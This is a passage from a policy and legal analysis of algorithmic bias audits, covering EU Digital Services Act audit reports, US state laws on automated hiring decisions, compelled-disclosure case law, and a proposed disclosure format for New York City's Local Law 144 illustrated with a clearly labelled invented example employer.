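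Scott and Jahangir (2026) wrote in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* on December 1 that some third-round reports had yet to appear. Most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025. Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would push people towards less safe sites and create privacy risks for adults. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Publishing a negative conclusion was evidently not enough to make Pornhub change its policy.

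### How much the opinions are worth

Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round DSA audit reports and found that FTI's audit of X was the only one with negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce risks to society. FTI found, among other things, that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system affected those risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's unfinished investigation, and hired another firm, BDO, for the next audit. BDO reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

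BDO was following guidance from an industry group whose members also include EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group advises auditors to withhold conclusions in many cases where the Commission is already investigating, because the Commission may have evidence they have not seen. In the first round, auditors did this for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Albert suspects they also fear legal liability if the Commission later disagrees with them. The public therefore doesn't get the auditor's view on the duties where there is most reason to suspect a breach.

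The published reports let outsiders compare FTI's conclusions with BDO's. In New York, an employer could switch auditors without naming either one. A change of auditor doesn't prove that a company went looking for a lenient one, since the DSA does not require platforms to keep the same auditor and rotation can protect independence.

The audit methods may be a bigger weakness than the choice of firm. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined how first-round auditors of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok checked compliance with three sets of rules about algorithms. It found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. The auditors worked to a general assurance standard that relies on inspecting documents, interviewing staff, and watching and repeating procedures.

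The researchers cite an earlier study of TikTok to show what this can miss. TikTok told test accounts that had never posted a comment that it had chosen 34 percent of the videos they saw because "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who only confirmed that TikTok provides explanations could still reach a positive conclusion. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to simulate users and record what the algorithm does, which would reveal such errors. The regulation already calls for tests of algorithms where the auditor has reasonable doubts, but leaves much of the decision to the auditor's judgement.

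Platforms' own data have a reputation for being incomplete, which Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, links to long-standing calls for outside verification. A DSA audit could provide that verification, but if the published opinion contains no figures, readers have to trust the auditor instead of the platform.

### What US states require

A state can require a company to hire an outside auditor, assess its own tool, report to an official or publish results. It can impose any of these duties without the others, and most recent state laws on automated decisions impose few of them:

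| Law or bill | Outside audit | Internal assessment | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189, due to start January 1, 2027 | No | No, unlike the act it replaced | The people affected |
| California privacy rules, automated decisions from January 1, 2027 | No | Yes | The people affected and a state agency |
| Illinois HB 3773, in force since January 1, 2026 | No | No | Employees |
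| Connecticut SB5, hiring tools from October 1, 2027 | No | No | Applicants and employees |
| New Jersey A4981, a bill | Yes, an independent assessment before use | Not the main mechanism | Workers and unions |

**Colorado**'s 2024 AI act would have required companies to run risk programmes, assess the impact of high-risk systems and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) replaced the act before it took effect and dropped all three duties (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

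Under Colorado's new law, a company must tell people before it uses automated decision-making technology for a major decision about them, such as hiring. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain it and the technology's role in it, and the person can ask for a human to reconsider, according to the Chinese-language news article *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). This explanation could help a rejected applicant more than a table of ratios would, but it can't show whether the tool rejects one group more often than another.

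A lawsuit by xAI could delay the start date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement was suspended. The state attorney general issued a revised draft of the rules on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

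**California** requires a risk assessment but doesn't require businesses to publish it or hire an outsider to write it. The state's rules on automated decisions also apply from January 1, 2027, but only to businesses that its privacy law covers (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations make these businesses assess the privacy risks of using automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring. The businesses must later send the agency basic information about their assessments, and the agency can demand the full documents.

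California's discrimination law also applies to hiring tools. *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in July that legislators were considering bills on testing and transparency.

**Illinois** prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers must also tell employees when they use AI for decisions such as hiring and promotion, but Cunningham and Witt report that the state has postponed the rules on how and when to give this notice. According to 葉, a separate Illinois law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, does require yearly independent audits. 葉 mentions it alongside California's law on general-purpose models.

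**Connecticut** borrowed parts of its framework from New York but left out the bias audit. Employers will have to state a tool's purpose, its trade name, the kinds of personal data it analyses and where the data come from. A court deciding a discrimination claim may consider evidence that the employer tested for bias, which gives employers a reason to test without requiring them to publish the results. Connecticut applicants could use the trade name to search for an audit of the same product, although New York doesn't require the name in the published summary.

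**New Jersey** may go further with A4981, an employment bill that an Assembly committee discussed on November 16, 2026, but did not vote on. The committee did advance three bills on automated decisions in insurance claims, tenant screening and mortgage lending. Brodner (2026), in *NJ lawmakers weigh new limits on AI use in business decisions*, writes that A4981 would make employers obtain an independent assessment before using a covered system and give workers and unions written notice. It would also require meaningful human oversight and let workers challenge adverse decisions. If only the employer saw the assessment, applicants would still lack the figures New York makes public.

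### A settlement with numerical targets

The US Justice Department's case against Meta shows what a regulator can demand with a court's backing. In June 2022 the Department accused Meta of using characteristics such as race and sex to decide which Facebook users saw housing advertisements, in breach of the Fair Housing Act. Meta settled the same day. It paid the law's maximum penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build a system to reduce differences between the people eligible to see an advertisement and those who saw it.

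The settlement calls this difference the variance. If women make up 50 percent of the eligible audience but receive 58 percent of the views, the variance for sex is 8 percent. The new system measures the audience as an advertisement runs and adjusts Meta's bids to bring the two shares closer together. Meta doesn't ask users their race, so the system estimates it. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection forbids such estimates in New York's bias audits.

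In January 2023, the Justice Department announced targets for Meta to meet by the end of that year. For the vast majority of housing advertisements, the variance had to be 10 percent or less in 91.7 percent of those advertisements for sex and 81.0 percent for estimated race or ethnicity. An outside firm, Guidehouse, would verify compliance, and the court's oversight was due to last until June 2026. Local Law 144 does not require employers to meet targets like these.

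Even clear targets can measure the wrong thing. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) bought advertisements to test Meta's system from outside. The system reduced variance, but it also raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. Meta could therefore meet its target partly by showing housing opportunities to fewer people in the better-served group. The researchers could criticise the targets because they were public, but they had to pay for their own experiment to support the criticism.

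### Testing every product on the same data

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body, tests face recognition software that developers submit voluntarily. It runs the software on its own collections of photographs and publishes the results under the developers' names. For *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of 8 million people.

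The report distinguishes false positives, which match photographs of two different people, from false negatives, which fail to match two photographs of the same person. When the software compared one photograph with another, false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Some algorithms from Asian developers did not show such a large gap between Asian and white faces.

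As with the plagiarism detector, an impact ratio based on correct results would hide differences of this size. If an algorithm wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 pairs from one group and 1 in 100,000 from another, the ratio is still 0.999.

Like the Gender Shades study, NIST's tests let buyers compare products directly, and the developer doesn't choose the tester or the data. But the results describe the version a developer submitted, running on NIST's photographs. They don't show how a shop or police force uses the product, what threshold it sets or how good its cameras are. Hiring tools would be harder to test this way because people don't agree on who should get the job.

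### The auditors promised to the White House

In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Both deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on September 29, 2026.

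Neither date is a deadline for publishing an audit, and a voluntary commitment does not give the public a legal right to see one. The companies may also have to choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are ready. They could still voluntarily publish the auditors' names and the audits' scope and conclusions.

OpenAI will face a firmer duty in Europe. Because ChatGPT is now on the list under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), OpenAI will have to publish an audit report on it and justify any redactions to regulators. That audit will cover OpenAI's DSA duties for ChatGPT, so it may not examine the internal controls that OpenAI has promised the White House an outsider will check.

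## How far can a government compel publication?

American courts let governments require businesses to disclose a lot of factual information, so New York could probably require a fuller report than it does. The harder problem is that an employer that publishes an unfavorable figure may give evidence to someone who wants to sue it.

### A low ratio as evidence

The DOJ Office of Legal Counsel's June opinion sets out three steps for adverse-impact claims under Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective practice with less adverse impact.

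A published audit helps mainly with the first step of a disparate-impact claim. In *Wards Cove* (1989), the Supreme Court held that claimants must identify the practice that caused an imbalance in an employer's workforce, not just point to the imbalance. An audit isolates one tool and shows how many people it passed over. It is weaker evidence if most of the data come from other employers, and it need not cover whether the tool is job-related or what alternatives exist.

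An employer that posts a ratio of 0.70 has therefore given applicants initial evidence for a case, while one that posts nothing has given them no reason to suspect the tool. A court could make the employer that posted nothing hand over its records, but usually only after an applicant had found enough facts for a plausible claim. *Null Compliance* cites economists' work on self-reporting, which found that companies publish results when publishing harms them less than withholding. Some may avoid calculating the ratio at all, which the study calls "deliberate ignorance".

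Legal advice can also give employers good reason to publish only the minimum. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) recommends that employers analyse their workforce data through lawyers so that attorney-client privilege protects the work, but privilege can't protect a summary on a public website.

A law against discrimination ought to produce evidence of discrimination, and the liability comes from other laws, not from Local Law 144. But the risk of liability falls on the employers that obey, because few publish their audit results and the Department seldom looks for the rest. Catching more of the employers that don't publish would reduce this unfairness without taking anything away from applicants.

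Employers can also face a claim for trying to fix a disparity. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did better. The Supreme Court ruled that this was discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for adverse impact. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.70 and then replaces the tool has created a record of a possible motive for the change. Under *Ricci*, however, employers may still consider how to make a test fair before anyone takes it, which is a good legal reason to audit a tool before using it.

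Applicants may be able to sue the vendor too. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday after employers that used its platform rejected more than 100 of his applications. A federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that Mobley could sue Workday as an agent of those employers (*Mobley v. Workday*). In May 2025 the judge let Mobley's age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The prospect of liability gives vendors another reason to withhold data from auditors. A New York audit would not have helped Mobley's age claim, because the law requires no figures on age.

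### What a safe harbour would give away

A safe harbour protects organisations from some legal consequences if they do what the legislature wants. *Null Compliance* found that no federal body had offered one for audits under state or local laws. New York City could not create a complete one, because a city cannot cancel claims under state or federal law.

Other laws offer partial models:

- **Credit for testing.** Connecticut courts will be able to weigh an employer's bias testing, but Cunningham and Witt explain that employers can't defend a discrimination claim by pointing out that an automated tool made the decision.
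- **A full defence.** The Massachusetts equal pay law protects employers that evaluated their own pay in good faith within the previous three years and made reasonable progress on any gaps.
- **Secrecy.** Federal lending rules keep certain self-tests by lenders out of discrimination cases if the lender corrects likely violations. A lender that voluntarily publishes the results loses this protection.

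Granting full immunity in exchange for publication would be a mistake under Local Law 144. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5, keep using the tool and have no liability to the people it rejected. The employer might even get immunity with an audit based on random numbers.

A narrower version would let applicants cite the published ratio when they file a claim, but require them to prove the disparity from the employer's own records. This would protect the employer from a verdict based on other companies' data, and the applicant could still bring the claim. The protection should apply only to audits that use data on real applicants, and should end if the employer ignores a large disparity. Nobody knows whether this protection would persuade more employers to publish.

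At the federal level, by contrast, the EEOC on July 6, 2026 withdrew guidelines from 1979 that had protected employers that analysed their own practices, found adverse impact and took reasonable steps in response. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on them as a defence. According to the National Law Review, if the EEOC also withdraws the Uniform Guidelines, employers will lose a safe harbour for selection procedures they have validated but will still be liable for adverse impact.

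### When does compelled disclosure become compelled speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. The justification a government needs depends on what it makes them say.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. He didn't mention that they might still owe the costs of the case. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to say so. Under *Zauderer*, a government can compel "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a company's services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. For other commercial speech, the government usually has to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and doesn't go much further than necessary. Compelled noncommercial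 speech generally faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

Two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, limit what reports a government can require. *NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a state law that made online businesses assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content, and plan how to reduce the risk. The court blocked this requirement because it forced companies to give opinions on what might harm children. It did so even though the reports would be confidential, since companies still had to write them for the state. The court contrasted the requirement with a privacy rule that makes companies disclose how many consumer requests they receive, which is purely factual.

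*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a law that required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court blocked those provisions because they made companies take positions on political controversies. It also blocked the requirement to report how many posts the companies had flagged in each category. Requiring a company to publish a number can therefore raise the same problem as requiring it to state an opinion, if the company has to make a contested judgement to produce the number.

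The main later case on AI disclosure is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that makes developers of generative AI publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes his reasoning that the disclosures are probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. But Lawfare notes that he reviewed the law more closely than courts traditionally review disclosure rules. He also warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later.

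xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. An outside brief from July, *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026), urges the court to apply *Zauderer*. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* expected a decision by the end of the year.

### Is a table of rates an opinion about bias?

Requiring a company to publish selection rates and impact ratios probably does not compel it to express an opinion. The table records how many people applied and how many advanced, and dividing one group's rate by another's adds no judgement about the cause. The disclosure is much closer to the count of consumer requests in *NetChoice* than to a report on what harms children.

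In 2009, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, used the *Zauderer* test to uphold New York City's rule that chain restaurants post calorie counts. The restaurants had objected to the implied message that calories matter more than other facts about food. An employer could similarly object that an impact ratio implies discrimination, but it can post its own explanation beside the table. The California decisions don't bind courts in New York, and nobody appears to have challenged Local Law 144 on these grounds.

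A duty to write "this tool is biased" beside every ratio below 0.8 would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge. In 2015, the federal appeals court in Washington struck down a rule that made some companies state that their products had not been found free of minerals that fund armed conflict in and around the Congo. The companies objected to the moral judgement in that label, and employers could likewise object to the word "biased", especially since a low ratio may be due to chance.

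A law that made employers publish an auditor's verdict would fall somewhere in between, because the opinion would be the auditor's but the employer would have to display it. The law would be easier to defend if the verdict concerned specific facts, such as whether the client's data were complete, and if the employer could publish a reply.

### Trade secrets

Vendors may also argue that an audit report would expose confidential information. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay compensation if it discloses them after promising confidentiality. A company that submits data knowing the government may disclose it has a much weaker claim. But in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made each tobacco brand's ingredients public.

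The risk depends on what the report contains. New York requires only the first two items in this table:

| Published information | What competitors could learn | What it could reveal about a person |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratios | Almost nothing about how the tool works | Little without the counts |
| Applicants and selection rate in each group | How many people apply and how selective the employer is | Someone's result, if the group is very small |
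| Tool name and version | Which supplier the employer uses | Nothing |
| Cut-off score | How the employer sets its threshold | Roughly how someone scored, if their result is known |
| Results for each job | Where the employer is hiring | More than pooled results, because the groups are smaller |
| Employers in a data pool | Some of the vendor's customers | Little |
| Code and model weights | How the product works | Possibly details from the training data |

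Like a restaurant's calorie counts, the figures New York requires describe the product more than they reveal how it is made. A vendor would have a stronger case for withholding its code, which readers don't need to calculate an impact ratio. A tool's name is hard to treat as a secret if applicants can see it on screen, and employers in Connecticut will have to disclose it.

xAI also claims that AB 2013 would expose trade secrets. Its request for an injunction failed, but the appeal could still affect how much technical detail a state can demand.

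### When a group is so small that readers can identify people

Suppose two Native Hawaiian women apply for a job and the published selection rate for their group is zero. A colleague who knows that one of them applied can tell that the tool rejected her. If one of the two had advanced, the colleague would not know which. The risk is therefore greatest when everyone in a group had the same result, which is more likely in a small group.

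Comparing reports can expose people too. If one report shows that 7 of 17 Native American women advanced, and an update that adds a month of data shows 7 of 18, the new applicant must have been rejected. Employers can create this problem by adding new data to old data every year.

A common safeguard is to hide small numbers. The US agency that runs Medicare, for instance, doesn't allow researchers to publish patient counts from 1 to 10. If New York applied the same threshold to the size of each group, the rule's scoring example would lose its two groups of four people but keep the group of 12 Asian women.

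Hiding one row isn't always enough. In the rule's résumé example, the tool advanced 18 of 41 Native American applicants, including 7 of 17 women. If both tables cover the same people, anyone can work out that it advanced 11 of 24 men. An employer that wanted to hide the men's result would also have to hide or merge another row.

This complicates the case for job-by-job results. A vendor's pool of several million applications poses little risk, but a table for one job at a small company might identify people. The employer could combine several years of data for that job or give the small groups' results only to the regulator, though Local Law 144 does not allow the second option.

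### Federal policy on adverse impact

In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 set out to end adverse-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted by Crowell & Moring. That September, the EEOC told its field offices to close every investigation based only on adverse impact by the end of the month, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). It gave complainants letters allowing them to sue. It has also cut many of the statisticians and economists who would work on hiring-software cases.

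The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion followed in June 2026. It would let employers defend a practice by showing that it rationally serves a valid business purpose, without the detailed validation studies in the Uniform Guidelines. It would also require stronger proof that the practice caused the disparity. The opinion does not address adverse-impact claims about age, such as Mobley's.

Neither the order nor the opinion changed Title VII. An employment lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* says private claimants can still sue. A New York employer with a low impact ratio therefore faces less risk from the EEOC than in 2023, but it is still exposed to private claims and to the state's ban on practices with a discriminatory impact.

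Changes to federal record-keeping could matter more for the audits themselves. According to the National Law Review, besides withdrawing the guidance in the Uniform Guidelines, the EEOC plans to end the duty to keep records that let employers analyse selection by race, sex and ethnicity. Local Law 144 would still require an audit, but more employers might lack the data for a good one.

### Federal action against state AI laws

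A separate executive order, signed on December 11, 2025, targets state AI laws. Its main instruments include a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and a Commerce Department list of "onerous" ones, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). The order names only Colorado's AI act, but Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* lists laws on automated employment decisions among those the order could affect.

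Two members of Congress, Evans (2026) and Nick Langworthy, have tried to add New York City's Local Law 144 to the Commerce Department's list. In a February letter to the Commerce Secretary, they objected that the law makes employers test for "disparate impact" across combinations of sex and race. The department had not published its list by June 22, according to WLF (2026), a pro-business legal foundation. Listing the law would not suspend it. Under the order, states with "onerous" laws could lose federal broadband money, but Local Law 144 is a city law, and it is unclear whether New York State would lose money because of it.

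The federal government's lawsuit against Colorado is a better guide to how it might attack the law in court. In April the Justice Department joined xAI's case and argued that Colorado's original act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities. The state agreed to pause enforcement the same day and later replaced the act, which left the argument largely untested.

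That argument is weaker against Local Law 144, which requires employers to measure disparities but not to reduce them. But the Office of Legal Counsel also objects that checking for adverse impact brings race into the evaluation of nearly every employment practice, and it calls categories such as "Asian" and "Hispanic" arbitrary. New York City requires an annual check that uses those categories. The city could reply that counting applicants by race does not treat any of them differently.

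None of these federal actions has repealed or suspended Local Law 144. Congress could override it, but the Senate voted 99–1 in 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft released in June 2026, would block state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. WLF notes that the draft would spare laws on how people use AI systems. Local Law 144 regulates how employers use hiring tools, so it would probably survive.

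## What should a compelled audit disclosure contain?

The figures New York City already requires are fairly easy to defend in court, but they leave out much of what a reader needs to interpret them. A better disclosure would keep all of these figures and add the facts whose absence has misled readers of the published audits.

The last column of this table gives the basis for each field. "Required" means DCWP's rule already makes employers publish it, and "recommended" means Gerchick and colleagues want future laws to require it. "Inferred" fields are in neither the rule nor those recommendations, but problems in the published audits suggest they are needed.

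| Field | Problem it prevents | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool and vendor | Nobody can find other audits of the same product | Competitors learn who supplies the employer | Recommended (vendor's name inferred) |
| Version and settings | An employer relies on an audit of an older model | The vendor has to number its releases | Recommended (settings inferred) |
| Employer, job and stage of hiring | Applicants can't tell whether the figures concern their job | One posting per job | Inferred |
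| Audit date | Nobody can check the one-year limit | None | Required |
| First-use date | An employer hides use that came before the audit | None | Required and recommended |
| Data period | Readers mistake old evidence for new | None | Recommended |
| Dates of the current version and of posting | A model change or late posting goes unnoticed | Very little | Inferred |
| Source of the data | Readers can't judge whose results they are | Very little | Required |
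| How the auditor combined and filtered the data | Nobody notices a favourable choice of records | An hour or two of writing | Recommended |
| Share of data from this employer | Applicants read other companies' results as this one's | May reveal how many customers the vendor has | Inferred |
| Reason for using test data or omitting a ratio | Employers use the exceptions without needing them | Very little | Required |
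| Applicants, rate and ratio for each group | Nobody can see a disparity | The audit itself | Required |
| Number selected in each group | Readers can't check a rounded rate | None | Inferred |
| Separate results for each job | One job's results cancel out another's | More tables and smaller groups | Inferred |
| Results at the cut-off in use and at others | The median hides a disparity among top scorers | Reveals the passing score | Recommended |
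| Confidence intervals | Readers mistake chance for bias, or bias for chance | A few lines of code | Inferred |
| Number of people of unknown race or sex | Ratios seem to cover everyone | None | Required |
| How many of them advanced, with bounds | Readers can't tell how much the gaps matter | Very little | Recommended |
| Results for further protected groups | Age and disability bias go unmeasured | Sensitive data that are hard to collect | Recommended |
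| Evidence that the tool predicts performance | A lottery looks as good as a skills test | Possibly an expensive study | Inferred |
| Auditor's name, interests and access | A check of a spreadsheet looks like a test of the tool | Some embarrassment | Inferred |
| Auditor's criteria | "Passed" can mean anything | None, if the auditor has written criteria | Recommended |
| Who reviewed the audit, and what the employer did | The employer posts the figures and forgets them | Possible evidence in a lawsuit | Recommended |

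The city's list oddly omits the number selected, even though the rule's own résumé example includes it. A published rate of 44 percent for 390 applicants could mean 170 to 173 selections. For 39,000 applicants, the range would span about 390 people.

For a tool built on a rented language model, the version field should also identify that model. Otherwise the model that does the scoring could change while the vendor's version number stays the same.

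The disclosure should also define its own race and sex categories. New York takes its categories from the federal EEO-1 form. Hsu reports that the EEOC used data from the form for six decades to look for signs of discrimination, then voted to stop collecting it. The form's categories have also changed over time. According to the EEOC's proposal to abolish the form, employers reported only four "minority" groups in 1966, and the category for two or more races dates from a change announced in 2005. Gerchick and colleagues found that auditors already varied in how they applied the categories, and they want the enforcing agency to set standard definitions.

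Evidence that the tool predicts performance could cost more than all the other additions together. The federal guidelines that tell employers how to validate a selection procedure may soon disappear, but the idea behind them will probably survive. The law firm NT Lakis reports that when the federal personnel office removed them from its regulations in July, it stressed that agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed procedures. Without an agreed framework, however, readers would learn little from the word "validated", so the field should give the number of people the study covered, the version it tested, what it measured and how strong the relationship was. An employer with no such evidence could enter "none", which would cost nothing and still inform readers.

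Gerchick and colleagues want the employer's response to identify who reviewed the results, explain how the employer makes decisions about algorithmic bias, and give the names and titles of people to contact. Lawyers will be tempted to fill the response with general statements of commitment, but asking for actions and dates would make that harder.

### A specimen

Brackwell Mutual is an imaginary insurer that uses an imaginary tool to screen applicants for one job. All the names and figures below are invented.

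| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Job and stage | Claims adjuster, Manhattan office; first screening of written applications |
| Tool | FitOrder 6.3, made by Quillmark, with its standard settings for insurance jobs |
| Use | FitOrder scores each application from 0 to 100. People who score 70 or more get a telephone interview. During the audited period, nobody read the other applications. |
| First use | February 3, 2025 |
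| Version 6.3 in use since | January 5, 2026 |
| Previous audit | November 14, 2025, of version 6.1 |
| Data | All 2,200 people who applied for this job from January 5 to August 31, 2026. No test data and no other employer's data. |
| This audit | Calculations finished September 18, report signed September 30, posted October 5, 2026 |
| Next audit due | September 18, 2027 |
| Race and sex unknown | 200 people, of whom 66 advanced. Applicants gave both details or neither. |
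| Auditor | Ostrander Pike, chosen and paid by Brackwell for the second year. It sells no other services to Brackwell or Quillmark. |
| Access | The auditor watched Quillmark export the records and had the tool rescore 200 past applications. All the scores matched. |
| Evidence of prediction | Quillmark studied 310 claims staff at three insurers using version 5.8. The correlation between scores and supervisors' ratings a year later was 0.21. |
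| Brackwell's response | The head of recruitment reviewed the results on October 1. From October 12, a recruiter will read every application that scores from 60 to 69. Quillmark will rerun the audit data without its measure of continuous employment by December 15. |

The results use the cut-off of 70. Each pair of numbers gives the people who advanced and the people who applied:

| Group | Men | Women | All | Selection rate | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
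|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 152 of 410 | 150 of 430 | 302 of 840 | 36.0% | 1.00 | Comparator |
| Asian | 42 of 120 | 45 of 130 | 87 of 250 | 34.8% | 0.97 | 0.80–1.17 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 58 of 180 | 62 of 200 | 120 of 380 | 31.6% | 0.88 | 0.74–1.04 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 2 of 7 | 3 of 9 | 5 of 16 | 31.3% | 0.87 | 0.42–1.81 |
| Two or more races | 13 of 40 | 15 of 50 | 28 of 90 | 31.1% | 0.87 | 0.63–1.19 |
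| Native American or Alaska Native | 3 of 10 | 4 of 14 | 7 of 24 | 29.2% | 0.81 | 0.43–1.52 |
| Black or African American | 44 of 170 | 66 of 230 | 110 of 400 | 27.5% | 0.76 | 0.64–0.92 |
| All with known race and sex | 314 of 937 | 345 of 1,063 | 659 of 2,000 | 33.0% | | |

The impact ratio for women is 0.97. In New York, Brackwell would also have to publish the rate for each of the fourteen combinations of race and sex, and the ratio for each combination that makes up at least 2 percent of the data. Readers can calculate both from these counts. The lowest ratio is 0.70, for Black men compared with White men.

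Brackwell also reports the widest disparity at two other cut-offs:

| Cut-off | White | Black | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 61, the median | 454 of 840 | 178 of 400 | 0.82 |
| 70 or more, in use | 302 of 840 | 110 of 400 | 0.76 |
| 85 or more | 92 of 840 | 28 of 400 | 0.64 |

### How different readers would use it

Suppose the tool rejected a Black woman's application in June. She learns from the posting that software made the decision alone and that nobody read her application. She can also see that 66 of 230 Black women advanced, compared with 152 of 410 White men, and that Brackwell is changing its procedure. She has grounds to ask for a human review or to seek legal advice.

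Even with published selection rates and impact ratios, a rejected applicant can't tell whether her own rejection was unfair. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* proposes a way to check individual decisions. The auditor changes the features that stand in for race, sex or age to the values of the favoured group, leaves the qualifications unchanged and scores the application again. If a rejection becomes an acceptance, the applicant has something specific to contest.

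In the study's tests, reviewing 5 percent of decisions this way found 55 percent of the people who had been harmed, compared with 6 percent when reviewers selected cases by group membership. But the study uses the same rescoring to define harm and to find it, which partly guarantees a high success rate. The method also misses any stand-in for race that nobody has listed. Even so, an applicant could use such a result in ways she could not use a group's ratio, and the employer could send it to her privately.

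A regulator can check most of the posting in minutes. The audit came within a year of the previous one, the totals add up, and all the data come from the version in use. The main gap is that Brackwell used version 6.3 for more than eight months when its only audits were of earlier versions. The evidence of prediction is also from an earlier version, 5.8. A regulator might ask Quillmark what changed between the versions and request the study itself. The regulator can also calculate that the tool would have advanced about 34 more Black applicants if it had advanced them at the White rate.

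A researcher can calculate that the gap between Black and White applicants has a z of 2.95, and that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 3 times in 1,000. The gap remains significant after correction for the table's six racial comparisons, but missing data on race weaken this conclusion. If all 134 rejected people of unknown race were Black and none of the 66 who advanced were, the impact ratio would be 0.57. In the opposite case, it would be 1.05.

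The table of cut-offs shows that the disparity widens among the top scorers, so a researcher would want to know whether recruiters interview high scorers first. The 24 Native American applicants are too few to support any conclusion, but a researcher could pool their results with those of other employers that use FitOrder 6.3.

### Public and confidential tiers

The applicant needs a page that she can read on a phone, and the researcher needs a file to load into a statistics program. The regulator may need records that nobody should publish. A single document would serve all of them badly, so the law could require three:

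| Tier | Contents |
|---|---|
| Public summary | Tool, job, stage, dates, main results, auditor, the employer's response, how to ask for another process and how to complain |
| Public data file | Counts for every group, job and cut-off, intervals, bounds, definitions of each category and an identifier for the dataset |
| Confidential file for the regulator | The full report, the auditor's contract, the validation study, the employers in any pool, the weight the employer gives the tool, and individual records without names |

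The confidential file should state how much weight the employer gives the tool, because that weight often determines whether the law applies. A regulator could then check the employer's reasoning without the employer having to tell applicants exactly how it chooses among them.

Confidentiality can easily become the default, because the employer and the vendor may both prefer it. The law should therefore list what may stay confidential and make everything else public. The public file could list each confidential document by title and date, so a journalist would at least know that a validation study existed.

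Individual records are the most useful item for catching a false audit, but also the most dangerous to store. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want regulators to verify a sample of audits by running the tool, which would be difficult without these records. Having the employer keep them in a fixed form and open them to the regulator on request would probably be safer than having a city agency hold every applicant's file. Because the employer could tamper with the records, the auditor should keep a sealed copy.

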